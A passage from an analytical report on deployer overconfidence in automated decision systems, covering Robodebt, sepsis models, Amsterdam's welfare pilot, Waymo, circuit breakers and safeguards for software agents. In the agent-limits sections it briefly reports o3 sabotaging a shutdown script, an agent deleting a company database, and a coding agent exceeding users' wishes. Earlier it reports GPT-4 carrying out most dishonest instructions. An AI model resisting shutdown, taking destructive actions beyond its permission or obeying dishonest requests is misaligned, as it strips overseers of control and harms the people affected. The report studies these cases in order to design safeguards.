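Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from 2001 to 2011. Each executive forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index and gave a low and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. The return should therefore have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.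 The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points.

This result is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. The decade also included two market crashes, but the ranges were too narrow even in the calmest quarters, when they contained the actual return 59% of the time.

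Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) analysed 14,800 such forecasts in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found that the executives' central forecasts were not systematically too high or too low. So the executives were overprecise but not too optimistic. They also learned from experience, giving considerably wider ranges after a return fell outside their previous range.

Forecasting the stock market is a long way from judging software. However, Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest and borrow more, though the data can't show that overprecision was the reason. (Only 5% to 8% of the executives invited usually answered the survey, and the others may have been more cautious.)

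An overprecise deployer may never get the correction that the executives got. The executives could compare their forecasts with the published return on a share index, but an agency that doesn't check its decisions has no figure to compare with its forecast.

### Software budgets

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 software and other IT projects, 92% of them at public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%. But a sixth of the projects overran their budgets by an average of 200% and their schedules by almost 70%.

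If these are simple averages, the other five sixths must have averaged about 8% under budget, so the typical manager in this sample was not too optimistic about costs. The managers' mistake was to treat a disastrous overrun as too unlikely to plan for, which resembles the executives' overprecision.

Later work with larger samples supports this. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that cost overruns in 5,392 IT projects follow a power law, which means extreme overruns are much more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the greatest risk of extreme overruns. They suggest that one-off designs and hasty decisions may explain this.

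Many automated decision systems begin as IT projects of this kind, but cost overruns are a poor proxy for wrong decisions about people. Accountants notice when a project runs out of money, whereas a false fraud finding can make the agency's budget look better. An overrun also doesn't show what managers believed, since they may have known that the budget was too low.

### Programmers with AI tools

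METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has measured beliefs and results in the same people. Its randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), covered 16 developers and 246 tasks from software projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

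Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. At that rate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes when AI was allowed, but the developers would believe it had taken 80. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

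The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which nobody can observe on a single task because each task is done only once, either with AI or without it. A benefits agency has the same difficulty, because it sees what its software decides but not what caseworkers would have decided about the same people.

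The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

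People still report gains that nobody has verified. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

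None of these programmers was deciding whether software should act on someone else, and their mistakes had little effect on them. The trial is most relevant to a manager who asks staff whether a new system is helping. Staff may sincerely say that it helps when it hinders, or the reverse, so the manager needs to compare the results with similar cases handled without the system.

### What organisations report about their own AI

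Surveys of organisations come closer to studying deployers but measure belief less precisely. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, a government-sponsored survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, covered 418 people who shape AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that 58% claimed confidence in their human oversight, but only 23% had fully implemented it.

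At least 35% were therefore confident in oversight that was not fully in place. This is the most direct sign of overconfidence among deployers, but it isn't conclusive. Partial oversight may be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, and a manager answering a short online survey may claim confidence without having thought much about it.

Nearly 250 organisations later assessed themselves with an online version of the index. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance, but only 20% had robust ways to detect unintended consequences or declining performance in a live system, and 17% had oversight suited to systems that learn or act autonomously. The organisations rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average and scored 44 out of 100 on the index. Fifth Quadrant concludes that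 they weren't overstating their progress. That seems a little generous, since their rating is equivalent to 59 out of 100, though the two scales don't measure quite the same thing.

Other deployers don't know how to judge their systems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2025) found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Its report draws on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*. Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* summarises the report's conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient because organisations lack knowledge or may do only the minimum. This isn't enough to show overconfidence, since an organisation that can't assess a risk is overconfident only if it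 also believes the risk is small. So few interviews also can't show how common the problem is.

Some managers use software despite having doubts about it. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, nearly two thirds of those who used software to help manage workers had concerns about its effects on workers. The most common concern was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which 28% mentioned, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. Mid-level managers often don't choose the software themselves, so their concerns don't show what the people who bought it believed.

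### Four rival explanations

A published forecast can be badly wrong even though nobody believed it. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, attribute bad forecasts to honest mistakes, deliberate deception or bad luck. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of A$7 million and cost A$102 million. The architect's son, defending his father, who had taken the blame, has said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget and that politicians chose it to win approval. If he is right, the real budget was about A$56 million and the final cost was less than twice that. Anyone who compared only the published budget with the final cost would then mistake deception for extreme optimism.

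Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that honest bias dominates in small projects and deception in big ones that matter to top management. This is a reasonable first guess, but political pressure gives people a motive to believe a convenient forecast as well as to invent one, so explaining a particular premature handover requires evidence about what the deployer did.

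A deployer may gain from its system's errors. A benefits agency, for example, saves money whenever its software wrongly refuses a claim. If the software also overpays some people, researchers can compare how quickly the agency fixes each kind of error after learning of it. If it fixes overpayments in a week but leaves underpayments for a year, overconfidence in the software is probably not the only reason the underpayments continue.

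A deployer that gains nothing from errors may still neglect them because other people bear the harm. Its handling of decisions that risk its own money provides a useful comparison. Suppose an agency requires two signatures before it pays a supplier A$5,000 but none before it cancels a benefit worth A$5,000. The agency evidently knows how to check a decision and has chosen to do so only where it would bear the loss.

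A deployer may also know of a warning and suppress it. Dated emails and drafts show who received an objection and what they did next. Someone who honestly trusts the system can be expected to answer a serious objection openly, or at least pass it on. Hiding it is strong evidence against honest misjudgment, but it doesn't prove that the person thought the objection was right. They may have thought it was wrong and wanted to avoid a delay.

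Finally, competition or a deadline may push a deployer to launch too early. Requests for more time would support this explanation, as would a list of checks postponed until after the launch. Carrying out those checks once the pressure is off would also support it, because an overconfident deployer would see no need for them.

### How delegation affects honesty

It is sometimes hard to tell a mistaken deployer from a dishonest one, because delegation lets people benefit from cheating without asking for it outright. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people could profit from misreporting ten die rolls. They earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, while one who always claimed a six would get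 60.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each roll | about 75% |
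| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A ministry that tells a supplier to maximise savings is using something like the dial. The instruction can lead to false debts without anyone ordering them, so the people involved can later deny that they wanted them.

Not every form of delegation had this effect. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter requested some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to humans and to machines. But the machines complied more often. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42% of fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a game about reporting income for tax,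 the figures were 26% and 61%. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the task at hand reduced the machines' compliance more than any other safeguard but usually didn't eliminate it.

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. A more lasting concern is that automation removes staff who might refuse an improper instruction. Such staff are a safeguard, as Michigan's reluctant fraud examiners had been.

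The participants were playing for cents, and nobody suffered visibly from a falsely reported die roll. Delegation also doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated their choices in a game about avoiding a shared loss. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated to other humans tended to pick those who would give the least away, so the temptation to delegate selfishly isn't unique to AI.

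### Five cases compared

The table applies the explanations to five cases from earlier sections. "No record" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Case | What the deployer believed | What it had been told | Who bore the loss | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Managers believed the firm's controls complied with the rule. No record of how likely they thought a malfunction was | A similar error had cost it $7.5 million ten months earlier. Staff did not act on 97 emails that morning | Mostly Knight, and some other investors | Honest misjudgment or carelessness |
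| Robodebt | Some officials thought averaging was an established practice. No record of a tested error rate for the debts | Another department had advised in writing that the method did not accord with the law | Benefit recipients, then the government through refunds and settlements | Suppressed warnings, with expected savings as a motive |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | DEWR thought the new law described what it already did | A query in 2021, a warning in September 2023 and draft legal advice in March 2024 | Job seekers, with partial compensation later | Honest misjudgment at first, then leaving the risk with others |
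| MiDAS | No record of the error rate that managers expected | The head of the policy unit testified that he had opposed the fraud decision trees. Staff later reported too many fraud findings | Claimants, while a state fund received the penalties | Gain from errors and neglected warnings, but no proof of intent |
| Minab | No record, because the Pentagon has not published its findings | An analyst's note that never reached the people choosing targets. Reported warnings about old data | The people killed and injured, and their families | Unclear. Anonymous officials blame expediency |

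Knight is the case most likely to be explained by overconfidence. The firm lost its own money, so neither gain nor indifference to its losses can explain what it did. The launch date of the stock exchange's programme may have added pressure, but Knight's controls had been inadequate since long before then.

Robodebt is the hardest case to describe as an honest mistake. ACS's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell already knew of the other department's 2014 advice when, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he misled that department. But many people were involved in deploying Robodebt, and they knew different things. Some could have been overconfident because others had kept the warnings from them.

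The best explanation for the cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework changes over time. DEWR seems to have misunderstood its own legislation at first, but overconfidence in the software can't easily explain why it let the cancellations continue for months after it received the draft legal advice. Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* quotes the Ombudsman's view that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it.

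The state gained from MiDAS penalties, and its contractor wanted more fraud findings, but these motives don't prove that managers wanted false findings. Records of how quickly the agency fixed errors in claimants' favour would help settle whether they did. For Minab, even the basic documents are missing.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Different deployers need different remedies. In the earlier example, the system has an 80% chance of working, and the deployer should pilot it before using it.

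An agency that believes the chance is 95% will deploy at once, but it will wait if a good test corrects its belief. An agency that knows the true chance but bears only a third of the possible loss will also deploy, and better testing won't change its decision. It will wait if a court or regulator can make it pay for the whole loss.

Liability works less well on the overconfident agency because it doesn't expect to pay. If it is 95% sure of its system, it would keep deploying until the threatened loss exceeded 190, more than three times the actual loss of 60. Large penalties can therefore fail to deter the most overconfident deployers.

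A deployer that profits from errors may welcome an accurate test because it shows how much money to expect. Managers who suppress warnings can also suppress a bad test result, unless an outside body receives it at the same time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw a similar distinction for large projects. They recommend forecasts based on the results of similar projects to correct honest optimism, and transparency, accountability and better incentives to prevent deception. These measures may not be enough where competition is the cause, because a firm that waits alone can lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. In that case, a rule has to bind both firms.

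Nobody can know for certain what a deployer believes before a launch, so it makes sense to combine independent testing with liability. Identifying the cause matters more after a failure, when a government has to decide what to change. Requiring more accurate software in response to Robodebt, for example, would not stop officials from withholding legal advice.

### When "overconfidence" becomes an excuse

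Calling a failure overconfidence can also excuse people who knew better. A manager who deliberately avoided finding out whether a system worked can use "We believed in the system" as a defence. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which discusses why planners understate risks, describes optimism bias as self-deception. If so, a person may hold a belief sincerely and still have avoided evidence against it, much as a participant in the die-roll experiment could turn the dial towards profit and leave the cheating to the machine.

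This objection is strong once a deployer has received a specific warning, because confidence is then no defence unless the deployer looked into the warning and had a reason to reject it. The objection is weaker before any warning, because hindsight can make an ordinary mistake look like a cover-up, and officials who expect to be accused of dishonesty for every error will have more reason to hide the next one.

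A deployer that sincerely trusts its software is also still responsible for the checks it skipped before letting the software cut off someone's income, just as a surgeon who overrates her skill is at fault if she operates without looking at the scan.

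## Trials, staged releases, limits and automatic stops

Reviewers' attention fades, and a deployer that misjudges its software may also misjudge its reviewers. Some safeguards don't rely on anyone noticing an error when a decision is made. A deployer can compare a system with the existing process before depending on it, expand the system's authority gradually, and set limits the system cannot exceed.

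### A randomised trial in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could safely make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%.

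The irreversible error here is a missed cancer, which nobody can identify on the day of the screening, so the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Over two years, there were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among 52,872 screened without it.

The trial was meant to show that the new method was not much worse, which is easier than showing that it is better. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The results were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly passed. The 12% reduction reported in many headlines could easily be due to chance.

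The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. They found 338 at screening with AI and 262 without it, and recalled practically the same share of healthy women. But the group screened with AI, which had 76 more cancers found at screening, had only 11 fewer in the next two years. Since the two groups were alike to begin with, some of the other 65 cancers would presumably have surfaced after that. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

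A trial also puts its own participants at risk. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that detection had declined.

The result supports only the arrangement the researchers tested. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, the radiologists were fairly experienced, and the trial used one AI system with one type of machine. The trial did not test letting the AI clear women by itself, so a hospital could not justify doing that by citing the result.

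### The sepsis model that hospitals installed first

Hundreds of American hospitals, by contrast, adopted a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers checked its scores. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the program, called the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

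The Michigan researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Chance would give 50%. Epic had reported about 76% to 83% (NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* gives 77% to 83%), but the researchers found 63%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about 12% of whom had sepsis.

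Epic had tested the model, but partly against the wrong target. Epic's definition of sepsis relied on how doctors had treated the patient, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order can count as a success without helping anyone.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and beat the old version at all four. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan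 to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's setting would miss many more patients, so a test at one site can't replace a test at another.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one four years after the Michigan study, so publishing a bad result evidently isn't enough to get a system withdrawn. No one has yet shown that the new version saves lives, because the 2026 study measured predictions, not deaths.

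### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and an investigation could delay payments, but a flag didn't automatically lead to rejection.

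Amsterdam began by running its welfare fraud model on past applications, where a flag had no consequences for the applicant. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong less often about non-citizens (33%) than about citizens (40%). Equal rates on either measure would be a reasonable definition of fairness, but a model generally can't achieve both when the true rate of problems differs between groups. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

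The city's data scientists then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between citizens and non-citizens almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, written for the pilot, described the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. Most failures lack this kind of dated record of what the deployer believed before launch.

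The live pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, contradicted it. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. Part of the problem was that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

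The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the team could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot because he would have found it very hard to justify continuing. The city put the cost at roughly €535,000.

Amsterdam's decision to stop the pilot looks right, though the evidence of bias was weaker than it sounds. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The pilot's failure to reduce investigations was a better reason to stop. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two, although the Pulitzer Center describes a parallel human check.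 Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens.

A pilot protects people only if the deployer will accept bad results. Amsterdam defined success beforehand and shared its results with outsiders. During Robodebt, by contrast, the department told its consultants that a final report was unnecessary.

### Waymo's widening service

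Driverless taxis make life-and-death decisions with nobody at the wheel, so a human can't check each one. California therefore requires staged release. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that light vehicles must complete at least 50,000 test miles in each testing phase.

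Completing the 50,000-mile phase without an injury crash is weak evidence that a system is safe. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo, the largest American operator, runs its taxis have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000. A system five times as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 39% chance of completing the phase without an injury crash. The phase can expose gross faults, but the main evidence of safety has to come from later stages.

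Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The rate of crashes involving a serious injury or a death was 95% lower, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The company produced these figures and chose the methods, although the crash reports behind them are public. An independent check also found fewer crashes, but the effect was smaller. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance Waymo has driven. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample.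 The institute's researchers had to classify crash descriptions by hand, and their paper, *Rise of the machines*, warns that this can't continue as fleets grow.

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than the American average (the 3/*n* bound again). Waymo has only recently driven about that far, and there have been deaths in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone.

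A more important gap is that Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. By May 2026 its cars had entered closed construction zones on freeways, and SFist (2026) reported that the company suspended freeway service, two weeks after a recall over cars driving into floods. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 construction-zone incidents and a recall of 4,000 cars, the fleet's sixth.

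Waymo changed its software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One of two recalls still had no fix by the end of the month (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

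Staged release did much of what it should. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the company could stop freeway rides and still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But when Waymo returned to freeways in July, it relied on a software fix that failed. Whatever test the new software passed didn't include enough of the closures that workers actually set up. A regulator also had to order the second stop.

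On city streets, Waymo has a better case for handing over life-and-death decisions than almost any other deployer. It knows how often people crash on the same streets, and it learns of its own crashes almost at once. A single bad decision can kill people, but not thousands of them. If the 82% figure is right, keeping human drivers for those miles would have meant 841 more injury crashes, so waiting for certainty would also have led to injuries. Nobody knew any of this when the first cars went out, and those early trips were justified because there were few of them.

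Military targeting meets hardly any of these conditions, since an army may never learn whom a strike killed and has no measured human error rate to compare against. Freeways didn't fully meet them either. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes its past mileage hard to interpret, and that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand. That standard seems too strict for streets where the cars already do better than human drivers. It makes more sense for a new kind of road, where Waymo hasn't yet shown that its cars do better and the road workers at risk never agreed to the experiment.

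### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic stops. Their *circuit breakers* halt trading for everyone, whereas a firm's own limit, like the one Knight Capital lacked, halts only that firm's trading.

The American market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next morning. A second mechanism, which exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash, covers single stocks. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

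On 24 August 2015, the single-stock pauses arguably made the market disruption worse. The S&P 500 fell just over 5% soon after the opening, too little for a market-wide halt. SEC staff, in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other. When many of the shares were paused or had not opened, traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth and withdrew. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly fell by more than 40%. Each pause was reasonable for the security it covered, but the securities depended on each other, much as Perrow's theory of tightly coupled systems would predict. Exchanges later changed how paused stocks reopen.

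The market-wide circuit breaker did better in March 2020, when price falls during the pandemic triggered it on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, its first halts since 1997. Trading resumed each time, and the index never fell the 13% that would have triggered a second halt in a day, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because the group's members had designed and run the mechanism, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without it.

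Economists have long worried that a trading halt could contribute to the fall it is meant to prevent, because traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt may rush to sell before it, pushing the price towards the limit. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a model to derive this *magnet effect*. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016, with a new breaker that paused trading at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. On 7 January the market fell to the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and regulators dropped the breaker after four days of trading. The two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in America, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

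The American working group found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. A pause gives people time to find an error, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be calm when it ends. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) studied single-stock pauses on Nasdaq and found that the pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that prices were more volatile afterwards.

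### When stopping is useless or dangerous

Halting trading for 15 minutes harms few people, because they still have their shares afterwards. But a ventilator, or a car in the middle lane of a freeway, can't simply stop. Designers of these systems have to find a safe state and a safe way to reach it, and the manoeuvre itself can go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misread the collision and then carried out its usual safety routine of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

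An automatic stop also doesn't help when the first error is irreversible. It triggers only after a certain number of errors, so it can limit a run of bad trades or false debts but not a missile strike on a wrong address. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database with a single command, so a rule that halted it after the second deletion would not have saved it. Decisions like these need a check or a delay before the system acts.

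### Limits on software agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can reach and to plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also advises them to require a person's approval at set points, for example before irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment.

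Requiring human approval brings back the problem of reviewer fatigue. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. The company built an automatic check to take over many of these decisions, but it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Deployers should therefore reserve approval for the few actions that matter and make the rest harmless by other means.

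Restricted permissions are the simplest of these. If an agent only needs to read a database, its key should not allow deletion, so that neither a bad instruction nor a bad model can cause data to be deleted. The method fails when a key permits more than anyone realised, as at PocketOS, or when the agent does harm with a permission it needs. An agent that issues refunds must be able to pay out money, so it also needs a daily limit on the total amount.

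Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Amazon's cloud service, for example, doesn't delete an encryption key immediately, because any data encrypted with the key would be lost for good. It disables the key and waits between seven and 30 days. Programs that still use the key start to fail, which alerts somebody while the key can still be restored. A delay without such a signal is less useful, because the deletion may go ahead before anyone notices the mistake.

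Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. Some storage services offer a lock that prevents everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a copy before a set date. With this lock, a company that makes a copy every hour can lose at most about an hour of work, provided it has checked that the copies can be restored. Backups can't undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

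The power to stop a task midway should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Palisade Research, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in seven of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Newer models may behave differently, but a deployer that can revoke the agent's access keys from outside need not rely on that. The deployer must also consider the damage a half-finished task can do. If an agent moves customer records by deleting each one from the old system before writing it to the new one, stopping it between the two steps destroys a record. Databases can avoid this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.

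### A worked design for a benefits system

Suppose an agency wants software to cancel the benefits of people who no longer qualify. The figures below are invented, but a real agency could set its own in the same way.

- *Daily cap*: the software can issue at most 100 cancellations per working day.
- *Notice*: each cancellation takes effect after ten working days, and payments continue until then.
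- *Random audit*: every day, auditors rework ten of the 100 from original evidence, such as the employer's payroll. This takes them two further working days.
- *Stop threshold*: when the auditors find the fourth wrong cancellation, the software automatically loses its access to the payment system, and the agency withdraws every cancellation still in its notice period.
- *Expiry*: permission lapses after 20 working days, and the count starts again only if a manager outside the project renews it.

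Auditors see one cancellation in ten, so on average the software will have issued about 40 wrong ones by the time the fourth enters the sample, however high the error rate is. The agency then has to add those issued during the two days that the audit takes. The averages are:

| Share of cancellations that are wrong | Wrong cancellations issued before the stop | Already in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | about 9 |
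| 20% | about 90 | 0 |
| 100% | 300 | 0 |

Barring extraordinary luck in the sampling, therefore, at most 300 cancellations can be wrong before the stop, and even then nobody loses a payment. Robodebt sent more than 20,000 notifications a week, so it would have sent about 12,000 in the same three days.

Smaller faults do more lasting damage under this design. At an error rate of 2%, auditors will find fewer than four errors in about 43% of the 20-day periods, and then nearly all of the 40 wrong cancellations take effect. A lower threshold would catch more of these faults but would also stop a good system more often. With the threshold at four, software that is wrong 0.5% of the time would trigger a false alarm about once in four years. It would also wrongly cancel about 125 people's benefits a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many caseworkers wrongly cancelled before.

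The agency can do better by asking why each error happened. A date mistyped by an official may be an isolated error, but if the software counted the notice period from the wrong day, it has probably done so for everyone in the same position. One such error should be enough to stop the software.

If each file takes an hour and a half, the audit would need about two full-time staff. They have to check each cancellation against the law as well as the software's own rules. DEWR's tests checked only against the software's rules.

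## Laws on human review, notice and appeal

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take some part in the decision, and entitle the people affected to some information and a chance to object. They generally don't set specific rules, such as making an agency cap its cancellations or delay them by ten days. Without such a rule, an agency doesn't have to do either.

### When a score counts as a decision

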